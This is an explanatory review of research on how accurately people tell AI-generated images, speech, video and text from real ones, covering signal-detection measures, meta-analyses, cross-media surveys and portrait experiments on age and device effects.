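# How well people can tell AI-generated media from real, and how that has changed

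## How the ability to tell generated media from real is measured

Generated media are images, speech, video or text that an AI model has wholly or largely produced. An item's generator is the model or product that made it, such as the face-making program StyleGAN2 or a commercial voice service. Generated items that imitate a particular person are usually called "deepfakes", but many others show a face or carry a voice that belongs to nobody. Unaided detection means judging whether an item is real or generated without detection software, a label or a chance to look up the source.

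Psychologists and computer scientists study how well people detect generated media unaided because people often have only their own judgement to rely on. Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, describe a bank manager in Hong Kong who in 2020 took a call from what sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The caller asked for transfers worth $35 million, and the manager sent $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong. In experiments on unaided detection, average accuracy ranges from the 50% expected from guessing to nearly 90%. Some of that variation comes from differences in the quality of the generators, but some comes only from the tasks experimenters set and how they scored the answers.

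### A typical trial

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, describe a fairly ordinary test that 1,667 adults took online between August 2025 and February 2026. In each trial, a small cross appeared in the middle of the screen for one second, followed by a single portrait. The person then pressed a button marked REAL or one marked AI, with no time limit. Everyone did four practice trials, learning the right answer after each, and then twenty trials without feedback. Ten of the twenty portraits were photographs, five came from the image generator inside ChatGPT-4o, and five came from Google's Imagen 3. Each generator had described a photograph from the collection and then recreated the portrait from its own description, which kept the real and generated portraits roughly alike. A white patch covered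 the bottom-right corner of every picture in case a generator had left a trace there.

In a single-item test, which psychologists call a yes/no task, people see one item per trial and judge whether it is real or AI-generated. Experimenters vary the details. Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, replaced the two buttons with a slider running from full confidence in one answer to full confidence in the other, and counted any response on the correct side of the midpoint as correct. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, used a website that, after a visitor's first five images, randomly limited viewing time to one, five, ten or twenty seconds or left it unlimited. They also excluded answers from people who failed to spot one obviously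 generated image, and let visitors tick a box if they had seen a picture before.

The choice of items matters at least as much as the response options. For the main phase of their experiment, Kamali and colleagues made more than 3,000 images and kept 450 that did not look generated at first glance. This selection, called curation, makes a test harder. Bray, Johnson and Kleinberg (2022), in *Testing Human Ability To Detect "Deepfake" Images of Human Faces*, used StyleGAN2 output without curation. Both approaches are defensible. Curated items show what a patient person can produce with a generator, and that may well be the person to worry about, while uncurated items show what the generator produces by itself.

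In a paired test, known technically as two-alternative forced choice, a person sees or hears a real and a generated item together and picks the generated one. Groh and colleagues used this format in their first experiment, where each face-swapped video played next to the original it was made from. Bray and colleagues decided against pairs because they found it hard to imagine a real misuse, such as a dating scam, in which the victim is shown two pictures and told that exactly one is fake. Mai and colleagues used both paired and single-item tests and acknowledge that their paired version was unrealistic. The paired test is a poor model of daily life, but it has a technical advantage over the single-item test in how answers are scored.

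### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Two proportions summarize the results of a test in which people see one item at a time and judge it as generated or real. The hit rate is the share of generated items that people correctly call generated. The false alarm rate is the share of real items that people wrongly call generated. Accuracy, the figure used in most headlines, is the share of all judgements that are correct.

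Two observers can have the same accuracy but make different errors. Suppose a test has 100 generated and 100 real items. Observer A labels 70 of the generated items and 30 of the real ones as generated. Observer B labels 90 of the generated items and 50 of the real ones as generated. A makes 70 + 70 correct judgements and B makes 90 + 50, so both score 140 out of 200, or 70%. But A misses 30 generated items and mislabels 30 real ones, while B misses only 10 generated items and mislabels 50 real ones.

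Accuracy also depends on the base rate, which is the share of items that are generated. If only 20 of the 200 items were generated and both observers judged each kind of item as accurately as before, A would still score 70%, but B would drop to 54%, because most items would be real and B gets half of the real ones wrong. Someone who called every item real without looking would score 90%. In most laboratory tests the base rate is one half, which is unlikely to match what people encounter in daily life.

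Using equal numbers of generated and real items is useful because it sets the chance level, the score expected from someone who cannot tell the two apart, at 50%. This holds however often the person answers "generated". Someone who gives that answer at random for a third of the items will, on average, be right about a third of the generated items and two thirds of the real ones, for an overall score of 50%.

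### Sensitivity and criterion

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, point out that hit rate, false alarm rate and single-item accuracy all depend both on how well an observer sees the difference and on how ready that observer is to say "generated". If the hit rate falls from one experiment to the next, the generators may have improved, or people may have become more trusting.

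Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, separates viewers' ability to tell generated media from real from their tendency to answer "generated". Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy street at night who hears what might be footsteps and has to decide whether anyone is coming. The evidence from sounds and vague outlines varies from one occasion to the next, even when the street is equally empty. Similarly, waxy skin or an odd earring in a portrait gives the viewer some evidence that the picture is generated. Generated portraits give more such evidence on average than photographs do, but the two ranges overlap. The viewer sets a threshold, called the criterion, and says "generated" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

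If the evidence follows a bell curve for real items and another bell curve of the same width for generated ones, the hit rate and the false alarm rate are enough to work out both quantities:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the area lies to the left of the middle, so z(0.5) is 0; z(0.7) is 0.52, z(0.3) is −0.52 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.25 to z, while a rise from 89% to 99% adds 1.10, which fits the intuition that the last few percentage points are the hardest to gain.

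Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. A d' of zero means that the observer cannot tell real from generated. The measure c is how far the criterion lies from the midpoint between the curves. A c of zero means no bias, a negative value means a bias towards answering "generated", and a positive value means a bias towards answering "real".

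| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 70% | 90% |
| False alarm rate | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy, half the items generated | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy, one item in ten generated | 70% | 54% |
| d' | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| c | 0 | −0.64 |
| Expected accuracy in pairs | 77% | 82% |

Under these assumptions, B distinguishes generated media from real better than A but loses the advantage by favouring the answer "generated". B would have scored 74% with a criterion at the midpoint.

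The same thing happens in real data. Kim and colleagues showed their portraits to both people and AI models. Adults in their twenties scored 88.5%, with an average d' of 2.33 and c close to zero. The model Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6%, but with a d' of 3.41 and a c of −0.97. It identified every generated portrait but also labeled almost a quarter of the photographs as generated.

Average d' comes out too low when tests are short and many people do well, as that comparison shows. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so researchers usually add half a trial to each count before they calculate d'. Each person in the portrait study judged only ten real and ten generated pictures, so even a perfect score gives a d' of 3.38 under this correction. No participant could have reached the model's 3.41, which is based on 198 pictures. Pooling answers across people largely removes this limit. When Kim and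 colleagues did this for everyone in their twenties, d' came to 2.41, still below the model's.

d' also assumes that the two distributions have equal widths, which Stanislaw and Todorov call particularly suspect. Testing this assumption requires more than yes/no answers, such as graded confidence ratings. If the widths differ, d' changes with the criterion. Because A and B have such different criteria, the small gap between their d' values would be weak evidence of a real difference in ability.

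The definition of c also varies between papers. Landy measures it from the centre of the curve for the "no signal" items instead of from the midpoint between the two curves. His worked example has 47 hits in 60 trials and 21 false alarms in 60, which gives a c of 0.385 by his definition and −0.20 by the formula above. The sign of c also reverses if a paper takes real items as the target, so that a hit is a photograph correctly called real.

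The criterion shifts far more easily than sensitivity does. Landy writes that a sensible observer lowers the criterion when signals are likely or missing one would be serious, and that real people shift theirs in the right direction but not far enough. Groh and colleagues found a similar shift within a single sitting. With each further video, their paid participants became 0.9% more likely to call a video a deepfake, whether or not it was one. By the last of about twenty videos, they did roughly 18% better on the deepfakes and 18% worse on the real videos. Groh and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy, so anyone who looked only at the hit rate would have wrongly concluded that practice was making people better.

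### Why pairs give higher scores

In a paired test, a tendency to answer "generated" does not affect the score, because one item is always generated and the person picks the one with more evidence of it. On average, the evidence is greater for the generated item by d'. The evidence for each item has a standard deviation of 1 and is independent of the other, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2. The chance of a correct choice is therefore the share of the standard bell curve to the left of d'/√2. For observer A, d'/√2 is 1.05/1.41, or 0.74, which corresponds to 77% correct.

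A person who scores 70% on single items should score 77% on pairs made with the same generator. The two formats agree only at the bottom of the scale, where a d' of zero gives 50% on both. People can still do poorly on pairs. Bray and colleagues cite an earlier paired test of faces in which people picked the generated one 49.1% of the time.

Mai and colleagues randomly assigned 529 listeners to judge speech clips either singly or in pairs, drawing on the same clips for both formats, so their results can be used to check the formula for converting between the two kinds of score. Listeners were right about 70.35% of single clips and 85.59% of pairs. The single-clip rates, 73.0% hits and 32.2% false alarms, give a d' of about 1.07, from which the formula predicts only 78% correct in pairs. Listeners probably did better than predicted mainly because both clips in a pair contained the same sentence.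 They could compare the clips word by word, but the formula assumes that each clip provides independent evidence. Pooling answers from listeners with different criteria also lowers the single-clip d' somewhat. A paired score can therefore be converted into a single-item score only roughly, and the conversion is least accurate when the two items are close copies of each other.

Groh and colleagues also found higher accuracy with side-by-side videos than with single ones. In Scientific American's *Are You Better Than a Machine at Spotting a Deepfake?*, Groh put accuracy on pairs at "about 80 percent on average". The paid participants who saw single videos were right 66% of the time. The two experiments used different videos, so the size of the gap means little. Some bias remains even with pairs. Landy notes that people often favour one of the two positions, so experimenters shuffle the order.

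### The generators that people were tested on

Any score also applies only to the generator that made the test media. Kamali and colleagues show how generated images have changed with a row of sample portraits, from the first generative adversarial network in 2014 to Adobe's Firefly in 2024. The table extends that history to the other media.

| Kind of generator | How it works | Examples and dates |
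|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | One network makes images, a second tries to tell them from photographs, and each improves against the other. | First version 2014; StyleGAN 2019; StyleGAN2 2020 |
| Neural speech synthesis and voice cloning | A network learns from recordings to turn text into speech, and cloning fits the result to one person's voice. | WaveNet 2016; VITS 2021; commercial cloning from short samples by 2023 |
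| Face swap | A network learns two faces and paints one over the other, frame by frame. | First widely shared videos 2017; Deepfake Detection Challenge videos 2019–2020 |
| Language model | A network writes by predicting one word, or piece of a word, after another. | GPT-2 2019; ChatGPT 2022; GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 2026 |
| Diffusion model | A network starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image that fits a written description remains. | Stable Diffusion and Midjourney 2022; SDXL 2023; Firefly Image 2 in tests of 2024 |
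| Text-to-video model | A network makes a whole run of frames from a description and keeps the motion consistent between them. | Sora 2024; Veo 3, with sound, 2025 |

Experiments lag behind this list. Each study has a generator date, when the model that made its items came out, and a test date, when people judged them, and these can be years apart. Mai and colleagues published their results on VITS speech two years after VITS came out. People in the portrait study were still judging images from July 2025 in February 2026, and Kim and colleagues reused those images to test AI models in June and July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released successors to the language models in the table. The gap between generator date and test date is one reason scores from different years disagree.

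## Reviews that pool many studies, and surveys covering several kinds of media

Researchers often combine conflicting scores in a meta-analysis, an average that gives more weight to more precise studies. In *As good as chance*, Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They searched in June and October 2024 and included only new experiments on "high-quality deepfakes", by which they mean generated media of any kind. They took 137 results of several types from these papers. The 67 that were plain percentages averaged 55.54%.

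| Medium | Results | Average | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.08% | 38.23–83.18% |
| Images | 18 | 53.16% | 42.12–64.64% |
| Text | 15 | 52.00% | 37.42–65.88% |
| Video | 26 | 57.31% | 47.80–66.57% |
| All | 67 | 55.54% | 48.87–62.10% |

Every interval includes 50%, but that isn't enough to show that performance is "consistently at chance level", as Diel and colleagues conclude. A confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data tolerably well, so when it includes 50%, guessing is only one of many possibilities. Someone who answers three out of four questions correctly has an interval from about 30% to 95%, which doesn't prove they were guessing. The eight audio results fit a true average of 75% about as well as one of 50%. To show that people guess, researchers would need a narrow interval around 50%, such as 48% to 52%.

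With so many participants, chance differences in who took part cannot explain an overall interval 13 points wide, so most of the width must come from disagreement between studies. If the 67 results were independent and counted equally, a 95% interval of that size would imply a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, with roughly one result in three below 28% or above 83%. The average is therefore a poor guide to the result of any particular test. Accuracy seldom falls far below 50% when half the items are generated, so some of the lowest figures are probably hit rates, which can be much lower.

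Diel and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 0.64 and translate it into a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, "worse than chance". An odds ratio compares two odds, and 0.64 converts to 39% only if the second odds are even (1 to 1). If the comparison is instead with real items, and people judge 65% of those correctly, the same ratio would mean that they detect 54% of generated ones. Even a true hit rate of 39% would be compatible with the overall average. People who caught 39% of generated items and recognised 72% of real ones would score 55.5% on a balanced test, with a d' of about 0.3. That is slightly better than chance, with a bias towards answering "real".

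A newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies, in which 13,197 people judged still pictures of faces. Average accuracy was 56.1%, which Stockner and colleagues report as above chance, and people did better on real faces than on generated ones. The average is almost the same as the one Diel and colleagues found, and it lies well inside their interval for images. The two analyses therefore do not conflict, but only the newer one rules out chance performance.

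Stockner and colleagues still found significant heterogeneity, meaning that results varied between experiments by more than sampling error would produce. They tested whether scores differed systematically with publication year, study quality, type of deepfake and the way people gave their answers, and found that the variables they assessed moderated both overall accuracy and the advantage for real faces. This does not establish a decline over time, because moderation can mean that scores rise or fall, and later studies may also use other types of deepfake and other response formats.

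### Reviews without an average

Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies from 30 papers in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*. They did not do a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in design and in what they measured. They searched five databases up to December 2023 and included only studies of imitations of existing people, which they considered potentially the most harmful. This excluded the invented faces used in much of the research on images. Each study also had to examine something that might affect detection, such as training or the viewer's age. The studies had between 19 and 11,088 participants, and 22 of the papers used videos with sound.

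When experimenters asked people directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.43%. The highest figure comes from a test that showed items in pairs. When the same researchers showed items one after another, accuracy was 69.92%, and the paired format alone can explain a difference of that size.

Other studies did not ask people directly whether what they saw was fake, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 83.5%. In the study with the lowest rate, people described what they thought the research was about, and none mentioned manipulated video. In the study with the highest, viewers commented on the quality of crude face swaps and mentioned visible faults in 83.49% of them. The chance level is not 50% for either figure, because participants weren't choosing between two answers. Thirteen studies used rating scales. In one, people rated a deepfake 3.70 out of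 7 for authenticity and a real video 4.18. That difference can't be soundly converted into a percentage correct, so Somoray and colleagues had good reason not to average such results.

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) covers only papers from 2025 and 2026. A search of Scopus, a large index of academic publications, returned 22,541 records. Ramos read titles and abstracts in order of relevance and stopped after 1,200 because the last hundred contained nothing suitable. Thirty studies met the main condition, that a reader could work out both the share of correct answers and the number of people who gave them.

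Accuracy in these studies ranged from 28% to 100%, and both extremes come from very small groups. The 28% is a hit rate, the share of machine translations that 20 language instructors recognised. The 100% comes from two expert poets who both identified the AI-generated poem. Ramos did not pool such different studies, but calculated an interval for each of 34 estimates. Eight intervals lay entirely above 50% and one entirely below, and Ramos concludes that people in general do not reliably do better than chance.

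Ramos's method of calculating the intervals weakens that conclusion. Each interval uses the number of people as the sample size, however many items each person judged. This avoids counting one person's answers as if they came from many people, but it makes small groups almost useless as evidence. Twenty people would have to average about 72% for their interval to lie entirely above 50%, and two people's interval would include 50% even if they scored perfectly. Two raters who identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy are therefore not counted among the eight results above chance.

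The same rule distorts the comparison between media. All three voice estimates were clearly above 50%, compared with three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. But ten of the text studies had 20 raters or fewer, often surgeons or lecturers judging documents from their own field. Some large groups also did badly with text, so small samples don't fully explain the difference. In one study, 565 people did about as well as chance when judging from social media posts whether an account was a bot.

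### One procedure for several media

A review that compares speech with images compares one laboratory's listeners with another's viewers, whereas a survey can use the same procedure for both. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) tested 1,276 people in North America with two online questionnaires that imitated a news feed. Participants scrolled through the items and were asked to browse at their usual speed. They received no feedback and did not know what share of the items was AI-generated. One group judged 96 images and 48 short clips of someone speaking, and a second group judged 48 clips but no images.

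Overall accuracy was 51.2%. People correctly judged 64.6% of the real items but only 38.8% of those with generated content. They could barely tell the two apart (d' of about 0.09) and leaned towards calling items real (c of 0.33). Because this result rests on 124,187 judgements, it is much stronger evidence that people were close to guessing than a pooled average with a wide interval.

This result, however, applies to the particular items that Cooke and colleagues chose. The generated items all came from tools available before 2024, and the generated faces came from the older generative adversarial networks. Half of the images were faces. People scored 46.6% on faces and 54.7% on landscapes. About half of all judgements were of images, so the image scores pull the overall figure down.

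Accuracy was highest for video with sound, at 54.5%. When Cooke and colleagues compared the same 30 clips with and without sound, accuracy was 55.9% with it and 50.7% without. They conclude in *As Good as a Coin Toss* that sound helps people detect generated video, but some of the apparent benefit may come from the answer format. Silent clips had two possible answers, while clips with sound had four: all real, only the picture generated, only the sound generated, or both generated. Of the 38 clips with sound, 23 contained something generated. Someone choosing among the four answers at random would be right 25% of the time if only the exact answer counted, and 55% of the time if any of the three "generated" answers counted for those 23 clips. Chance accuracy for clips with sound was therefore not 50% under either scoring rule.

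Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, recruited 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022. They excluded people who took an unusually short or long time or gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609. They randomly assigned each person to judge one medium (images, speech or news articles). Half the items were generated, and people rated each one from −3 (definitely non-human) to +3 (definitely human). The generated faces came from StyleGAN2, the speech from Tacotron 2 and the articles from GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

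| | Cooke and colleagues | Frank and colleagues, US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 49.4% | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Speech | 53.7% | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Silent video | 50.7% | – | – | – |
| Video with sound | 54.5% | – | – | – |
| News articles | – | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

German participants were seven or eight percentage points better than American or Chinese participants at telling real speech from AI-generated speech. The gap is probably due to a weaker speech generator, not better listening skills. Each country heard clips in its own language, from a model trained on that language, and Frank and colleagues noticed that the German clips sounded more robotic and noisier.

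German participants scored 45.9% on images, and this result also did not come from guessing, although Frank and colleagues write that most people in their survey simply guessed. The Germans rated 78.6% of the generated faces as human but only 70.9% of the photographs, whereas guessers would have treated the two alike. They noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The generated faces came from an earlier experiment whose designers had checked them for obvious faults, which may have made them look cleaner than the photographs.

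Before the survey, Frank and colleagues predicted that images would be the most convincing medium and text the least. But people found generated speech easiest to detect, even with the German clips left out. People also detected speech more accurately than images in the survey by Cooke and colleagues, and speech had the highest average accuracy in the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues. These results may reflect the state of speech generators at the time more than any special human ability to hear fakes. Frank and colleagues suggest that a speech system has the harder task because it must reproduce a fixed sentence with a believable voice, pitch and rhythm, while a language model can continue an article in many acceptable ways.

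People who do badly on one medium may do well on another, so the averages in both surveys can also make individuals look worse at detection than they are. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, tested the same participants on real and generated faces and voices. Participants performed above chance on both, but skill with one did not amount to a general ability to detect generated media.

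### Why pooled results say little about change

A study's publication year is a poor guide to the age of the generator it tested, so ordering these reviews by date is a poor way to look for a trend. Frank and colleagues finished testing two months before ChatGPT appeared and published more than a year after it, so a meta-analysis that sorts studies by publication year would list their GPT-3 articles under 2023. The papers that Ramos selected as the most current evidence include one from March 2026 in which surgeons judged manuscripts written with ChatGPT-4, which dates from 2023. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (October 2026) drew on nine earlier studies of generated faces to argue that people have little sensitivity to the flaws of "contemporary" fakes. Its first example was an experiment on StyleGAN2 faces.

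The dates when the reviews' searches ended add a further delay. Somoray and colleagues published in 2025 but stopped searching in December 2023. Diel and colleagues stopped in October 2024, before the release of Veo 3 and of the image generator in ChatGPT-4o. Ramos's search is recent enough to include newer generators but covers little more than a year of publications. Ramos suggests that accuracy has not meaningfully improved over time, or at least has not kept pace with the generators. That period is too short to test this, and the suggestion rests on the studies' similarity to earlier work.

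Experimenters also decide how hard their tests are. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites a video experiment in which detection accuracy was 24% for high-quality deepfakes and 71% for poorer ones. Testing only high-quality items, as Diel and colleagues did, may hide change altogether. Suppose only one in a hundred of a generator's faces was convincing enough to test in 2020, but almost all were by 2024. Accuracy could be the same in both years, even though convincing fakes had become far easier to produce.

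Differences in selection and subject matter can even reverse the apparent trend. *What you see is not what you get anymore* (Högemann, Betke and Thomas, 2025) compares a result of 48.2% on faces from StyleGAN2 with a later experiment by Kamali and colleagues, in which 50,444 people scored about 75% on pictures from newer generators, including Midjourney and Firefly. The later test included full-length figures and group scenes as well as portraits, and such pictures give a generator more opportunities to make a visible mistake, so the higher score does not necessarily mean that people had become better at detection.

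The mix of media also differs between reviews. Most of the papers that Somoray and colleagues found used video, while 24 of Ramos's 34 estimates concern text. For example, people might always score 70% on face-swapped video and 50% on text. If text then grew from a fifth of the studies to four fifths, with the rest on face-swapped video, the pooled average would fall from 66% to 54% even though neither the generators nor people's skill had changed.

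Comparing generators within one test avoids most of these problems, because the same people judge all the output under the same conditions. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* (2026), a review of studies that recorded where people looked, describes an experiment in which participants were worse at telling real faces from StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 images than from the output of older generators. One study in Ramos's review found a larger difference, with people recognising 63.7% of the generated images overall but only 29% of those made with the generator FLUX.1-dev.

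## Experiments with still images

Early experiments on generated images mostly used faces, according to the survey of earlier work in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on generated pictures as legal evidence. Programs could make a convincing face years before they could turn a written description into a believable kitchen or street. After general-purpose image generators appeared in 2022, researchers began to test pictures of all kinds. Average accuracy in these experiments ranges from about 48% to 85%, and the lowest figure is for images from one of the oldest generators.

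### Faces from adversarial networks

In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid mixed StyleGAN2 faces with photographs and asked people to tell them apart. Participants were right 48.2% of the time. On average, participants also rated the generated faces as more trustworthy than the real ones. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), Kim and Kim list this among the reasons people cannot rely on a feeling of unease to alert them to artificial faces.

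Nightingale and Farid's title calls AI-generated faces both indistinguishable from real ones and more trustworthy. These claims are not entirely consistent, because viewers who could see no difference at all would have given both sets of faces the same average rating for trustworthiness. Something about the generated faces, perhaps more regular features, affected how people felt about them without making them suspicious.

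Lago and colleagues (2022) compared several face generators in one experiment. According to *Can You Trust What You See?*, faces from newer generators deceived viewers more often than those from earlier ones and sometimes looked more realistic than photographs. Because all the faces were tested in the same experiment, a change of audience or task cannot explain the difference. Kamali and colleagues connect this difference with the finding that people were less likely to question the authenticity of faces that looked trustworthy.

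Miller and colleagues (2023) found that people judged some generated faces to be human more often than they did actual human faces, especially when the faces were White. They called this effect *AI Hyperrealism*. In signal detection theory, such viewers have a negative d'. For instance, the German participants in the survey by Frank and colleagues had a d' of about −0.24 on StyleGAN2 faces, if every rating other than "human" counts as "generated". Someone who knew about this pattern could do better than chance by reversing every answer.

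All three experiments date from a time when the best face generators made only faces. StyleGAN2 was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a collection of tightly cropped portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and its images had the same format, with one head facing roughly forward against a blurred background. They had no hands and seldom any writing that viewers could check for mistakes.

### Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3

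Kim and Kim took their real photographs from the same Flickr collection, but their participants did far better. Kim and Kim ran the portrait test of 2025 and 2026 that Kim and colleagues later repeated with AI models. The original analysis covers 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 and the later one covers 1,667, because they used slightly different exports of the data. Average accuracy differs by 0.06 percentage points between the two analyses.

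The average participant judged 85.2% of the twenty portraits correctly. The median was 90%, because a minority with low scores pulled the average down. Participants identified 84.7% of the generated portraits and accepted 85.7% of the photographs as real, so their accuracy did not come from calling everything generated. These rates, pooled over all participants, give a d' of about 2.1. Nightingale and Farid's 48.2% accuracy corresponds to a d' just below zero if their viewers made both kinds of error about equally often.

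People could detect portraits made in 2025 but not faces from a 2020 generator, probably in part because of how the experimenters used the generators. StyleGAN2 was trained on the Flickr portraits themselves, so it reproduced their lighting and texture along with their faces. ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 worked from written descriptions of the photographs, which can convey a red scarf or a tilted head much better than the grain of a particular camera. The new portraits therefore matched the photographs in subject but not necessarily in finish. Participants' own accounts fit this explanation. The cues they ticked most often were a painting-like appearance (68.6%) and texture (65.3%).

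Recruitment and practice also favoured high scores. Participants found the test through online communities and social media, and their only reward was a score report and a playful title based on their performance, so the test probably attracted people who enjoy such puzzles. Practice trials had shown them examples from both generators. Kim and Kim add that growing familiarity with generated pictures may have helped, but say that a test given at one time cannot show whether people have improved.

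The portraits were not crude enough for every observer to spot, though. The 19 AI models that Kim and colleagues tested on the same images scored between 58.3% and 92.8%.

People detected 88.9% of the Imagen 3 portraits but 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o. Both sets appeared among the same photographs, so they share a false alarm rate of 14.3%, and the two hit rates convert to a d' of about 2.3 and 1.9. Fifteen of the 19 AI models also did worse on the ChatGPT-4o portraits, so the difference probably comes from the pictures rather than from human eyesight. Kim and Kim warn against treating it as a lasting ranking of the two products, since writing the descriptions differently might have changed the result.

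The same pattern appears on mobile devices and on computers.

| | Mobile | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,330 | 334 |
| ChatGPT-4o portraits detected | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Imagen 3 portraits detected | 88.3% | 91.7% |
| Average time on a ChatGPT-4o portrait | 3.2 s | 3.5 s |
| Average time on an Imagen 3 portrait | 2.7 s | 2.9 s |
| Fall in overall accuracy per year of age | 0.61 points | 0.23 points |
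| Fall on ChatGPT-4o portraits per year of age | 0.76 points | 0.63 points |
| Fall on Imagen 3 portraits per year of age | 0.48 points | 0.10 points |

People correctly identified generated portraits faster than real ones, by about half a second on mobile devices. This may be because viewers can stop looking once they find one flaw, but careful viewers have to keep checking a real photograph because nothing in it proves that it is real.

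### The fall with age

Age made a much larger difference than the choice of generator, as the later analysis by Kim and colleagues shows.

| Age group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20–29 | 88.5% |
| 30–39 | 87.7% |
| 40–49 | 80.5% |
| 50–59 | 71.8% |
| 60–69 | 65.9% |

Accuracy was nearly the same for participants in their twenties and thirties, then fell by six to nine points with each further decade of age. Because 78% of the participants were under 40, the overall average mainly describes young adults. If each age group counted equally, the average would be about 79%, which is still far above chance and is a better figure for comparing this test with surveys of the general population.

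The ability to tell generated pictures from real ones, measured by d', fell with age. The criterion, which measures bias towards answering "generated" or "real", stayed close to zero in every age group, so people in their sixties were about as likely to lean towards either answer as people in their twenties.

Kim and Kim found that the decline with age was much steeper on mobile devices. Across a 40-year age difference, the slopes in the first table amount to a loss of 24 points on mobile devices and 9 points on computers. Because half of the portraits each person saw were photographs, the slopes also imply that accuracy on photographs fell by about 0.6 points per year of age on mobile devices, but by only about 0.1 on computers. Older people using computers were therefore almost as good as younger ones at identifying photographs as real and Imagen 3 portraits as AI-generated, and did worse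 mainly on ChatGPT-4o portraits.

Small screens may explain this, since the website showed portraits at up to 450 pixels across but limited them to 350 on narrow screens, and nobody could zoom in. But participants chose their own device, and 65-year-olds who take an online test at a computer may differ in other ways from those who use a phone. Few of the computer users were over 40, so their slopes are also less certain.

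Among mobile users, women in their fifties scored 7.7 points lower than men of the same age, and women in their sixties 16 points lower. There was no comparable gap at younger ages. Kim and Kim also found no such gap among computer users, but had too few older participants in that group to rule one out.

After the twenty portraits, participants rated how confident they were that they could detect AI images and how often they came across such images. People who gave higher ratings tended to score better, and older people gave lower ratings. In Kim and Kim's statistical model for mobile users, these two ratings and a third, on attitudes to AI, account for about a fifth of the decline in scores with age. Most of that fifth comes from confidence and almost none from attitudes to AI. It is doubtful that low confidence caused any of the errors, because people rated their confidence after the test,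 when those who had found the portraits hard already had a reason to doubt themselves.

The link between confidence and accuracy shows only that more confident people scored higher than less confident ones, which could happen even if all of them overestimated themselves. An earlier study by Labajová (2023), summarised in *Can You Trust What You See?*, found a pronounced gap between how well people thought they could identify generated material and how well they did. The Nation (2026) reports that a majority of Americans in the spring 2026 Yale Youth Poll were highly confident that they could identify generated images and videos. The poll also showed respondents headshots from a stock library and from Google DeepMind's generator Nano Banana 2.0, but two pairs of pictures were too few to establish whether any one person's confidence was justified.

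Twenty portraits give only a rough measure of one person's accuracy. If everyone in their twenties had a true accuracy of exactly 88.5%, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 points. The actual figure was 10, so luck accounted for about half of the variance between young adults. For people in their forties, the standard deviation was 14.2 points, and luck explains a smaller share of the variance. People of that age differ more in ability, and their average of 80.5% includes some who detect generated portraits as well as a typical 25-year-old and others who do little better than guessing.

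The checklist of cues gives some indication of what successful viewers noticed, although a faulty "select all" control recorded nearly every cue as ticked for 202 participants. After excluding the faulty responses and adjusting for age, sex and device, Kim and colleagues found that texture was the only one of nine visual cues associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 points. People who said they had relied on the eyes or on abnormal text did worse than others. Kamali and colleagues collected popular guides to spotting generated images and found that they often mention misaligned eyes or odd pupils. The eyes in the portraits in Kim and colleagues' study may no longer have contained useful mistakes, or people may have turned to the eyes when they had found nothing else.

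### Pictures of people in more complicated scenes

Kamali and colleagues sorted their images by complexity into close-up portraits, full-length figures, posed groups and candid groups. Full-length figures include hands, shoes and a setting, and people in groups must also touch, overlap and cast shadows believably. The study used images generated with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, along with 149 photographs for comparison. Visitors to the website made 749,828 judgements and left 34,675 comments.

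Kamali and colleagues used the images and comments to classify visible faults into five groups:

- anatomical, such as hands with the wrong number of fingers
- stylistic, such as shiny or plastic-looking skin
- functional, such as an object that could not work as intended
- physical, such as a shadow that does not match the object casting it
- sociocultural, such as behaviour that would be out of place in the culture shown

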